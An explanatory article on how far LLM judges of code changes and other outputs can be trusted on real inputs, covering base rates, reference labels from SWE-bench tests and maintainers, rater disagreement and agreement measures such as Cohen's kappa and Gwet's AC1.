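# How reliable LLM judges are on real inputs, compared with small curated evaluation sets

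## What an LLM judge does and what a test of it measures

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, used to grade things such as chatbot answers, summaries, legal arguments and code changes. Software teams use judges to decide whether a code change may enter their product, and researchers use them to score thousands of outputs that nobody has time to read. Before relying on a judge, people usually compare its verdicts with human verdicts on a small set of examples, often a hundred or fewer, and report how often the two agree. They then use the judge on unlabelled material with a quite different mix of cases, and the agreement figure can be a poor guide to how often its verdicts are right there.

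### What goes in and what comes out

*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of LLM judges in software engineering, describes the judge as a function. It takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item to grade and, optionally, a reference such as a known correct solution. It returns a result, sometimes with an explanation or suggestions. A pointwise judge grades one item at a time, a pairwise judge picks the better of two, and a listwise judge ranks several. Grades for single items can use different scales. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, lists options including pass or fail, a rating from 1 to 10 and a count of mistakes.

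An LLM judge of code changes usually outputs accept or reject. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 patches to Django, a web framework. Each reviewer received the text of the bug report and a copy of the Django code with the patch applied. It could open files, run commands, and write and run its own tests. It had no access to the internet, the official fix, or the tests that determined whether a patch counted as correct. The prompt told the reviewer to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters; remarks about style or speed went into a feedback field. The reviewer returned a pass or a fail, with a list of findings.

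Changing the prompt, the inputs or the settings gives you a different judge. *BuggyMLE* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems repair machine-learning code with planted bugs, uses a judge that reads the diff (the lines a change adds and removes) alongside a record of which bugs caused the failure. The judge runs no tests, but it has something close to an answer key, which the Django reviewers lacked. The effort setting, which controls how much work the model does before it answers, also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong Django patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. A claim to have validated Claude as a judge is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prompt, inputs and settings.

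The rule for handling malformed replies is also part of the judge. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) found that one general-purpose configuration of Qwen, an open model, answered in the required format on only about 44% of inputs, so someone has to decide how to count the rest. Shen and colleagues had far fewer malformed verdicts (15 in 810 reviews) and counted each as a failure to accept, which raises the judge's score when the patch is wrong and lowers it when the patch is correct.

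### From chatbot rankings to merge gates

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its name and much of its popularity. The researchers wanted to compare chatbots on open-ended questions, where no simple program can check the answer and human grading is slow and expensive. Six models answered the 80 two-part questions in MT-Bench, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. On the first part of each question, GPT-4, comparing answers in pairs, agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

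Those figures leave out ties. When ties are included, and a case where GPT-4 switched its preference after the two answers swapped places also counts as a tie, agreement drops to 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% between two humans. GPT-4 still does as well as a second human, but the agreement rate depends heavily on which votes are counted. Zheng and colleagues also tested how a reference answer affects a judge's grading of mathematics. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 passed an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 cases. When the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand, it did so in 3 of 20.

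Software engineering researchers quickly took up LLM judges. He et al. counted one study in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 26 in 2025 by August. By 2026, the volume of code changes was adding pressure to use them. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) reports that the number of changes entering Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. On the Claude Code team, which keeps its code separately, an unresolved finding from the AI reviewer blocks a merge (the step that adds a change to the shared code), and a classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from its maintainers.

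### Repeatability, agreement and real inputs

According to *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), people usually validate a judge by reporting its correlation with a reference that the judge's own users have chosen. They then use that one figure to decide whether the judge gives the same verdict twice, whether its verdict matches the reference label (the verdict that the testers treat as correct), and whether that match holds on all the inputs the judge will receive in use.

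Repeatability is the cheapest to measure, since it needs no labels: run the judge again and compare. Results differ a good deal. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, put 29 pairs of answers to two small OpenAI models, 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of runs went against the same judge's majority verdict. That was a harsh test, because Yagubyan chose pairs of nearly equal quality and shuffled their order between runs, so some of the flips probably come from order and not from chance. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), which had Claude models check code for security flaws ten times over, about 81% of runs landed on the most common verdict. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, repeated 20 of their high-effort Opus reviews and not one verdict changed. (Twenty repeats are not many; they leave room for a true flip rate of up to about 16%.)

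That same Opus setting showed no observed inconsistency when repeated, but it accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found a starker gap between consistency and validity in two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both scored above 0.95 on self-agreement. Every pair of answers appeared in both orders, yet the judges' choices between the first and second answer departed from an even split by 19 and 12.5 percentage points. High self-agreement doesn't rule out this kind of bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would agree with itself perfectly.

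Agreement among several LLM judges is also a poor substitute for agreement with humans. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three LLM judges with three human annotators on analyses of human-rights cases. On one criterion, comprehensiveness, agreement was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the humans, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Yet each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average, at 0.16 to 0.33. These low correlations could reflect poor judging, but they may be partly due to the humans agreeing too little to provide a consensus for the judges to match.

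Repeatability limits accuracy, because a judge whose verdict on a change flips between runs cannot match a fixed label every time. Only a comparison with labels can show whether the verdicts are right, and it covers only the labeled items. Moving from a curated set to real inputs can affect the judge's reliability in two ways. Its error rates may shift, because real changes can be easier or harder than the curated ones, or of a different kind. Even if the error rates stay the same, a different mix of good and bad changes alters how likely each kind of verdict is to be right.

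### The same judge on 100 changes and on 10,000

For example, a code judge might reject 80% of bad changes and 10% of good ones. The 80% is its *detection rate*, which statisticians call sensitivity and machine-learning researchers call recall. The 10% is its *false rejection rate*. A team tests the judge on a curated set, a small collection of selected items, with 50 bad changes and 50 good ones. The team then uses it on 10,000 real changes. The *base rate* is the share of inputs that are bad according to the reference label. It was 50% in the test but is 5% among the real changes.

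| Verdict | Curated: bad | Curated: good | Curated: all | Real: bad | Real: good | Real: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 40 | 5 | 45 | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Accept | 10 | 45 | 55 | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| All | 50 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

A table like this, with verdicts in the rows and labels in the columns, is called a confusion table. The columns give the judge's two rates, which are the same on both sets. It rejects 80% of bad changes (40 of 50 and 400 of 500) and 10% of good ones (5 of 50 and 950 of 9,500). The top row gives *precision*, the share of rejections that are right, which is 89% on the curated set (40 of 45) but 30% on real changes (400 of 1,350). Precision is lower on real changes because there are 19 good ones for every bad one, so rejecting 10% of the good ones produces more rejections than rejecting 80% of the bad ones.

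Write $d$ for the detection rate, $f$ for the false rejection rate and $b$ for the base rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

A rejection multiplies the odds that a change is bad by $d/f$, which is 8 for this judge. On the curated set, the odds rise from 1:1 to 8:1, a probability of 89%. On real changes, they rise from 1:19 to 8:19, a probability of 30%. The same arithmetic applies to screening for a rare disease, where doctors may confuse the share of sick people who test positive with the share of people testing positive who are sick.

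Acceptances, by contrast, are right more often on real changes (8,550 of 8,650, or 98.8%) than on the curated set (45 of 55, or 82%). Plain agreement, the share of all verdicts that match the label, rises slightly from 85% to 89.5%, but accepting every real change unread would score 95%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, falls from 0.70 to 0.39.

Shen and colleagues did this calculation for their own reviewers. If half of the incoming patches are wrong, 67.5% of those that Opus accepts at high effort are correct. If one in six is wrong, the share is 91.2%, but 83.3% would be correct with no reviewer at all. Among Django patches that had passed the benchmark's own tests, roughly one in six failed stricter tests. Both calculations assume that Opus's error rates on 90 selected patches also hold for the incoming ones.

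### Deciding single cases and estimating totals

Whether 30% precision is acceptable depends on what happens after a rejection. If the code judge is used to block merges, it cuts the share of bad changes among those merged from 5% to about 1.2%, but it also stops 950 good changes. That may well be worthwhile if a colleague just takes a look at each stopped change, but probably not if a coding agent rewrites working code in response. Either way, whoever runs the judge needs to know its detection and false rejection rates on real changes, as well as the base rate of bad changes. Repeatability also matters here because, where verdicts flip between runs, resubmitting the same bad change will sometimes get it through.

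Records from a deployed system show only part of how reliable an LLM judge is. Meta's RADAR, described in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), has landed hundreds of thousands of changes, which engineers later reverted at a third of the rate of other changes. But RADAR combines an LLM review with policy rules, risk scores and fixed checks, and it sends riskier changes to people, so the changes it lands should be reverted less often even if the LLM contributes nothing. The revert rate also covers only changes that landed, so it doesn't show how often the system held back good ones.

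Other users of a judge don't act on single verdicts but need an overall figure, such as the share of an agent's repairs that work. *BuggyMLE* uses its judge this way on thousands of repair attempts. Random flips in the verdicts do less harm here because they tend to cancel out. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) had the same patches for 43 programming tasks judged three times. The average scores were 66.70, 66.47 and 66.40, but within a single task the highest and lowest of the three scores differed by 4.46 points on average.

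Grading more changes does not remove a judge's systematic error. The code judge rejects 13.5% of real changes when 5% are bad, and grading ten million of them would only estimate that wrong figure more precisely. Suppose another judge grades 10,000 changes, 500 of them bad, and misses 250 of the bad ones while rejecting 250 good ones. It would correctly estimate the bad share at 5%, even though half its rejections were wrong and half the bad changes got through. Good evidence that a judge estimates totals accurately is therefore weak evidence that it can decide which individual changes to accept.

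When a judge's totals are used to compare two groups, its errors also have to affect both groups equally. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) used a judge to check whether proposed code changes came with evidence that somebody had tested them, and compared 1,454 changes by AI agents with matched changes by people. The agents scored higher. But on a labelled set of 25 changes, the judge wrongly withheld credit from people more often than from agents (38% of labels against 23%), enough to add about 20 percentage points to the agents' apparent lead. Those figures rely on labels that the two human raters settled jointly with the first author. Under one rater's original labels, the errors slightly favoured people instead, and Dautovi and Wu chose not to correct their totals with either set.

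## Deciding what counts as the correct verdict

Anyone scoring a judge first has to decide which verdicts to treat as correct, and that choice can reverse the result. Dautovi and Wu got opposite answers about which group their judge favoured, depending on whose labels they used. For code changes, the reference labels usually come from one of six sources.

| Source | What it measures | Cost | How it errs |
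|---|---|---|---|
| The project's own tests | Behaviour on the cases that developers thought to test | Little per change, once the code runs in a clean environment | Passes bugs outside those cases; fails correct fixes that differ from the original |
| Stronger generated tests | Behaviour on more cases | Computing time, plus people to check the new tests | Misses fewer bugs, but may require incidental features of the original fix |
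| One expert | One person's reading of the requirements | Skilled time for every change | Oversights and personal taste, with no second opinion to expose them |
| A panel | The balance of several readings | Several times as much | Shared blind spots; a majority can hide a real split |
| A maintainer's merge decision | Whether the project would take the change, style included | The time of a few busy people | Varies between maintainers; mixes bugs with matters of style |
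| Reverts and other later events | Harm that somebody noticed and traced to the change | Little work, but a long wait | Misses unnoticed harm; leaves out changes that never went in |

The right source of labels depends on the decision the judge will make. Shen and colleagues told their Django reviewers to ignore style, so the decision of a maintainer (a developer who can accept changes into a project) would have been a poor label for their purposes. That decision may be the best label available for a judge that decides whether changes can be merged.

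### Tests that pass bad changes

The best-studied tests are those in SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI agent gets a report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. SWE-bench then runs two groups of tests that the agent never saw. The first group failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it, while the second passed both times and is used to check that nothing else broke. A change counts as correct if it passes all the tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each candidate.

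In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 changes that had passed on SWE-bench Verified, which runs only the test files that the original fix modified. When they ran all the other test files too, 68 of the changes (7.8%) failed. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing changes from the 30 top-ranked agents, about one in five. In one Django task, 25 wrong changes had passed because the original test used only text passwords, not numbers.

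Sometimes a verdict is wrong because of a fault outside the tests. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests but also repaired the program that reads the test logs. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) counted 79 verdicts on SWE-bench Verified that changed because of that repair alone.

Stronger tests can wrongly reject correct changes, because a model that sees the developers' fix while writing tests can turn incidental details of that fix into requirements. Yu and colleagues' method includes a step that loosens such tests. Wu and colleagues report that Yu's team also inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 with new tests of this kind, and revised or removed them. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) therefore scores generated tests both on rejecting wrong changes and on accepting correct ones. Its best configuration reproduced the reported bug on 59% of 619 tasks, but its tests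 also judged every sampled change correctly on only 9%.

More tests can also reveal differences in behavior that reviewers cannot judge as right or wrong. Wang and colleagues generated tests that showed 260 of their 877 changes behaving differently from the developers' fix. They inspected 77 of these by hand, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. The share of wrong changes is 29% if the undecided ones count as correct and 85% if they are left out.

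Test results are much better labels for small, self-contained problems. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) draws some of its tasks from programming contests, whose organisers design tests to catch wrong solutions. A check of 216 repairs that passed the tests but differed from the known answer found only 4 wrong.

### Tests that fail good changes

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit that mainly concerned the opposite error. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks.

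In 35.5% of these tasks, the tests enforced details that the description never gave. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, developers had fixed three bugs in a single change, and the tests checked all three although the task described only one. Unstated requirements also favour a model that has seen the answer. One Django task needs a parameter called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows it recalling that parameter from a later version of Django.

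OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% fault rate among them can't be applied to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty tasks mean that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. The research group Epoch AI had estimated only 5% to 10%.

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these under the supervision of a researcher, who finally counted 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731). Five engineers per task, working in parallel, counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Nobody examined the 445 unflagged tasks as closely, so the count omits any faults in them.

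In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used two LLM judges to look for overly strict tests. The judges read only the task description and the tests. Both judges flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened the tests on the flagged Verified tasks, and 61% of the 2,186 changes that had failed now passed. Some of those changes are probably wrong, since loosening a test also lets more incorrect changes pass. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed changes passed.

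A judge scored against tests like these is marked wrong when it catches a bug the tests miss or accepts a sound fix the tests reject. These label errors also lower its measured detection rate more on real inputs, where bad changes are rarer, than on a balanced curated set. Suppose the judge is perfect, but the labels are wrong on 2% of good changes and 2% of bad ones. In a set of 50 good and 50 bad changes, 50 are labeled bad, 49 of them correctly, so the judge's measured detection rate is 98%. Among 10,000 real changes with 500 bad ones, 490 bad changes and 190 good ones are labeled bad. The judge rejects 490 of those 680, so its measured detection rate is 72%.

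### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared SWE-bench's verdicts with those of people who maintain the projects its tasks come from. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The changes came from five models, of which the oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each change. They reviewed the changes on GitHub, much as they normally would, and either accepted each one or requested revisions.

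The automated grader in this comparison is SWE-bench's test suite, not an LLM judge. METR's result therefore shows how much two possible reference labels differ, but doesn't give an error rate for any judge.

On average, the share of changes that passed the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share that maintainers would merge. Maintainers are also inconsistent. When METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, they accepted only about 68%. Using this as the baseline, METR divided the merge rates by 0.68, so a model with a raw merge rate of 34% scores 50%. The test pass rates needed no adjustment because the human-written changes all pass the tests. After the adjustment, the gap is 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

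Dividing by 0.68 is correct only if maintainers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones and never accept a bad one. If they accept some bad ones, the adjusted merge rate is too high and the true gap is wider.

The 68% also comes from very few changes. If it means 32 of 47, the 95% interval (by Wilson's method) runs from 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The two gaps imply that about 58% of changes passed the tests and maintainers would have merged about 23%. The adjusted gap would then be about 15 points with a baseline of 54% and about 29 points with a baseline of 80%. It would vanish only if maintainers accepted as few as 39% of the human changes. So the gap is very probably real, but 24 points is a rough estimate. METR's error bars also treat the changes as independent, although many address the same task and four people gave all the verdicts.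 The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one maintainer each, so we can't tell whether their results reflect the project's standards or that person's strictness.

Maintainers rejected some changes for failing to fix the bug or for breaking other code, and others for poor style. Anyone who wants a judge to catch bugs should record these reasons separately. But strictness about finishing touches doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, because METR got a similar result when it counted as accepted every change that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable.

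METR names several limitations. The maintainers had no continuous integration, the automatic checks that normally run on a proposed change. The issues were old, and a maintainer might have recognised the fix the project had merged. Each agent had one attempt, while human contributors can usually respond to feedback, so METR does not present the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also now more than a year old.

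The main analysis also assumes that maintainers would reject every change that fails the tests. METR checked 31 failed changes covering 27 issues and found a valid change for only one issue. It did not pick those changes at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%. Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest that, on the tasks they flagged, tests reject good changes considerably more often than that.

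### Waiting for reverts

Later events, such as reverts, provide labels from actual use, but only after a delay. A revert that describes the fault is strong evidence that a change was bad. The absence of a revert is much weaker evidence that a change was good, because few people may run the faulty code, or a developer may fix it without a revert. Teams also revert sound changes, for instance when plans shift. As with Meta's RADAR, reverts cannot reveal false rejections.

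### When raters disagree

A single expert's label can depend on which expert gives it, and it doesn't show whether others would disagree. In a study that Wu and colleagues describe, Le and colleagues had 35 professional developers assess 189 patches, with five independent verdicts on each. All five verdicts agreed on 118 patches (62%), and at least one differed on the other 71.

The simplest remedy is a majority vote. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. Voting helps less with real reviewers, because they read the same vague bug report and tend to overlook the same edge cases. OpenAI still found 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified after three experts had screened every task.

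Reviewers can also discuss a change until they agree. This works well for oversights, where one reviewer can show the other an input that crashes the program. On matters of judgement, the more senior or more stubborn reviewer may prevail. It's worth keeping the original votes to see how much the discussion changed the result.

Another option is to keep the spread of raters' opinions. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish ordinary disagreement from *rating indeterminacy*, in which a single rater considers more than one verdict reasonable. Suppose ten reviewers split five to five on whether a change is right. Five may be sure that it is right and five sure that it is wrong, or all ten may find either verdict defensible and have picked one because the form required a choice. The votes are the same in both cases.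 Under their model of how raters choose, Guerdan and colleagues prove that the underlying opinions cannot be recovered from such votes unless the instructions tell raters exactly how to answer when several verdicts seem right.

This can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. An LLM that finds the same changes debatable as the reviewers do may still show poor agreement with them, because it rejects those changes when forced to choose and the reviewers accept them. Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 tasks, such as rating comments for toxicity and summaries for factual consistency. The judge that best matched forced choices performed up to 31% worse in use than the one their own method picked. In the toxicity example in their preprint, which compared eight models, the best judge ranked seventh when scored on forced choices.

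Part of this is simulated, because the datasets held only people's forced choices. The researchers had to assume how often someone who picked one verdict would also have accepted the other, and they tried a range of rates. The experiments show how badly the usual method can go wrong, but not how badly it does with a particular team's reviewers.

Guerdan and colleagues suggest that the remedy requiring the least effort is to write instructions that settle the debatable cases, or to add a clearly defined "maybe" option. If that isn't possible, raters and the judge can each mark every verdict they consider reasonable. A team that already has forced-choice ratings can collect both kinds of rating on a small subset. In the experiments, 100 items worked almost as well as the full data. If only forced-choice ratings are available, comparing the spread of the judge's repeated verdicts with the spread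 of human votes is better than comparing single verdicts.

### How far a judge can agree with people

Disagreement among reviewers limits how often any judge can agree with them. Let $p_i$ be the share of reviewers who would reject change $i$, out of $n$ changes. The best a judge can do is to give the more popular verdict every time. Its expected agreement with a randomly chosen reviewer is then

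$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(p_i,\,1-p_i),$$

while two randomly chosen reviewers agree with each other at a rate of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[p_i^2+(1-p_i)^2\right],$$

which is never higher. Take 100 changes, with reviewers unanimous on 60 and split 70 to 30 on the other 40. The best possible judge agrees with a reviewer 88% of the time, and two reviewers agree 83% of the time.

A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by giving the usual answer. This could explain why GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than a second human did in Zheng and colleagues' study. More starkly, a judge that accepted all 47 of the human-written changes, as the projects themselves once did, would agree with METR's maintainers only 68% of the time.

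A judge may still be more accurate than a single reviewer. In the example of 100 changes, a judge that always gives the popular verdict matches the panel's majority every time, while one reviewer matches it 88% of the time. To show that a judge is more accurate, a team has to score both against a label that neither helped to produce, such as the majority verdict of the *other* reviewers or a test that exposes the bug.

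Unusually high agreement with the labels can be a bad sign. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge agrees with 90% of them. A judge that reaches 95% on a large sample must be repeating some of the labels' mistakes, perhaps because somebody tuned its prompt on those labels or because another LLM wrote them.

### Checking every label

Teams often notice label errors when a judge disagrees with a label and turns out to be right. Correcting only those labels inflates the judge's score, because nobody rechecks the wrong labels that the judge agrees with. Suppose 20 of 200 labels are wrong, the judge is right on 160 changes (80%), and rechecking always finds the correct label. The table compares a judge whose mistakes are unrelated to the label errors with one that tends to make the same mistakes.

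| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels that the judge agrees with | 144 | 156 |
| Wrong labels that the judge agrees with | 4 | 16 |
| Agreement before any recheck | 74% | 86% |
| Agreement after rechecking disputed labels only | 82% | 88% |
| Agreement after rechecking every label | 80% | 80% |

The inflation is small in the first case and serious in the second. Shared mistakes are quite likely, since a model may miss the same subtle bugs that a human labeller misses. Rechecking only the labels that one judge disputed also makes a comparison of two judges less reliable.

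Disputes are still a good way to find errors. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which generated tests flagged 16 of 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. A follow-up found that ten of the 16 were mislabelled and six were false alarms. These results don't show how many of the other 241 labels are wrong.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an established one. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports 86 disputed results. A third test agreed with the new system on 55 of them and with the established one on 31. The researchers reclassified none of them, reasoning that a third test run only on disputed samples cannot establish which system was right. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* likewise reports investigating disputed results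 without changing the performance figures.

For a judge of code changes, a team can avoid most of these problems by fixing the rules before anyone sees a verdict:

1. Write down the decision that the judge will make and the question that each label has to answer, such as "Does this change fix the reported bug without breaking anything else?" State whether style counts.
2. List the evidence that labellers may use, including which tests to run and what to do when one times out.
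3. Settle the hard cases you can foresee: behaviour that the bug report leaves open, a partial fix, an old bug that the change merely exposes. Add an "unclear" verdict and define when to use it.
4. Have two people try the rules on about 20 changes from outside the evaluation. Revise the rules where their answers diverge, then freeze them.
5. Have two people label each change separately, without seeing the judge's verdict or explanation. Save both votes before they talk, and let a third person decide what they cannot resolve. (OpenAI's engineers similarly formed their own view of each SWE-Bench Pro task before they read the automated analysis.)
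6. Compare the labels with the judge's verdicts, then have someone who doesn't know those verdicts recheck every label. If that is too much work, recheck all the disputed labels and a random sample of the rest. With a sample of one in four, each error in it stands for four.
7. Apply every correction to all the judges under comparison. Publish the scores under the original and the corrected labels, with the unclear changes counted first as good and then as bad.

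## Choosing a measure of agreement

Once the labels are settled, a team can fill in a confusion table for its judge. Most people then want to summarize it in a single number, but the popular measures give very different results when bad changes are rare. The table below scores the code judge from the running example, which rejects 80% of bad changes and 10% of good ones. The middle columns give its scores on the curated set, where half the changes are bad, and on the 10,000 real changes, where 5% are bad. The last column is for a judge that accepts every real change without reading it.

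| Measure | Curated set | Real changes | Accepting every real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.70 | 0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.45 | undefined |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The choice of measure hardly affects a judge's score on the balanced set, but on real changes the same judge with the same error rates scores anywhere from 0.37 to 0.90, depending on the measure.

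### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement, $p_o$, is the share of verdicts that match the label. It is (40 + 45)/100 on the curated set and (400 + 8,550)/10,000 on real changes. The last column of the table shows its weakness, since the judge that accepts everything scores highest there.

Cohen's kappa asks how much better the judge does than a random one that gives each verdict equally often:

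$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_e$ is the agreement that the random judge would reach. The code judge rejects 13.5% of real changes, and 5% are bad. If it picked its rejections by lot, it would agree with the label on 0.135 × 0.05 + 0.865 × 0.95 = 82.85% of changes. It actually agrees on 89.5%, so it gains 6.65 of the 17.15 points that were available above chance, and kappa is 0.39. On the curated set chance agreement is only 50%, the judge gains 35 points of a possible 50, and kappa is 0.70. A judge that accepts everything gains nothing over chance and scores 0.

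Kappa therefore exposes the lazy judge, but its value still depends on the base rate. In terms of the detection rate $d$, the false rejection rate $f$, the base rate $b$ and the share of changes that the judge rejects, $r = db + f(1-b)$,

$$\kappa=\frac{2b(1-b)(d-f)}{r(1-b)+b(1-r)}.$$

With $d$ = 0.8 and $f$ = 0.1, kappa is 0.70 when 50% of the changes are bad, 0.65 at 20%, 0.39 at 5% and 0.12 at 1%. On a widely used scale, the judge's agreement would fall from "substantial" to "slight" even though its error rates stayed the same.

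This is why kappa values from sets with different base rates can't be compared. A judge that rejects 70% of bad changes and 20% of good ones has a kappa of 0.50 on a balanced set. A judge that rejects 90% of bad changes and 10% of good ones is better on both counts, but its kappa is only 0.43 on real changes if 5% of them are bad. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tests judges of chatbot replies to users with psychosis, chose kappa on the grounds that it handles class imbalance robustly. That is partly right, because a judge that always picks the common verdict gets a kappa of zero, but imbalance still lowers the kappa of other judges.

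The opposite mistake is to dismiss every low kappa as an effect of imbalance. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen et al., 2026) compared three LLM judges with the majority vote of three people on 200 runs of coding agents. For two kinds of violation, needless changes to the computing environment and wasted resources, each judge's kappa was between −0.02 and 0.01. The paper attributes such scores largely to the rarity of violations, which can push kappa towards zero even when raw agreement is high.

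Rarity can shrink kappa, but it can't make it negative, because kappa always has the same sign as $d - f$. Suppose that 2 of 200 runs contain a violation and the judge flags two other runs instead. Agreement is 98% and kappa is −0.01, but the judge has missed both violations. Kappa describes this judge better than agreement does, although with so few violations, catching one would have raised kappa a great deal. Rarity also doesn't explain the results on a more common violation, where the agent reads the wrong set of files. By the benchmark's count, this happened in more than a fifth of code-writing runs for every agent and model tested. One judge reached a kappa of 0.85 on it, and the other two got 0.08 and −0.01.

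### Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is the observed rate of disagreement. For $D_e$, put all the verdicts and all the labels into one pool, draw two at random and ask how often they differ. On real changes the judge gives 1,350 rejections and the labels mark 500 changes as bad, so 9.25% of the pool is "bad". Two draws differ 2 × 0.0925 × 0.9075 = 16.8% of the time. The observed disagreement is 10.5%, so alpha is 1 − 0.105/0.168 = 0.37. (The exact formula draws without replacement, which matters only in small samples.)

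Alpha can handle more than two raters, missing ratings and ordered grades, which makes it popular for panels. It falls with the base rate much as kappa does. It also treats all raters alike, so high alpha among several judges doesn't show whether they are right. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified the grading instructions for a panel of LLM judges without using human labels. The judges then agreed more with each other, but not more with people.

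Gwet's AC1 has the same outer form as kappa but a different idea of chance. With two verdicts,

$$\text{AC1}=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi),$$

where $\pi$ is the average of the judge's and the labels' shares of "bad". On real changes that makes $p_e$ 16.8%, so AC1 is (0.895 − 0.168)/0.832 = 0.87. Oddly, AC1 takes as chance *agreement* the very number that alpha takes as chance *disagreement*. Gwet's reasoning is that raters guess only on hard items, and that a lopsided set of verdicts is a sign that few items were hard.

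Researchers use AC1 when most of their data fall into one category. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses it because some of the reviews it covers include or exclude nearly all papers, so a few errors would sharply lower kappa. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) plots both measures for GPT-4o's judgments of search results. In the most one-sided groups, kappa drops towards zero, while AC1 continues to vary.

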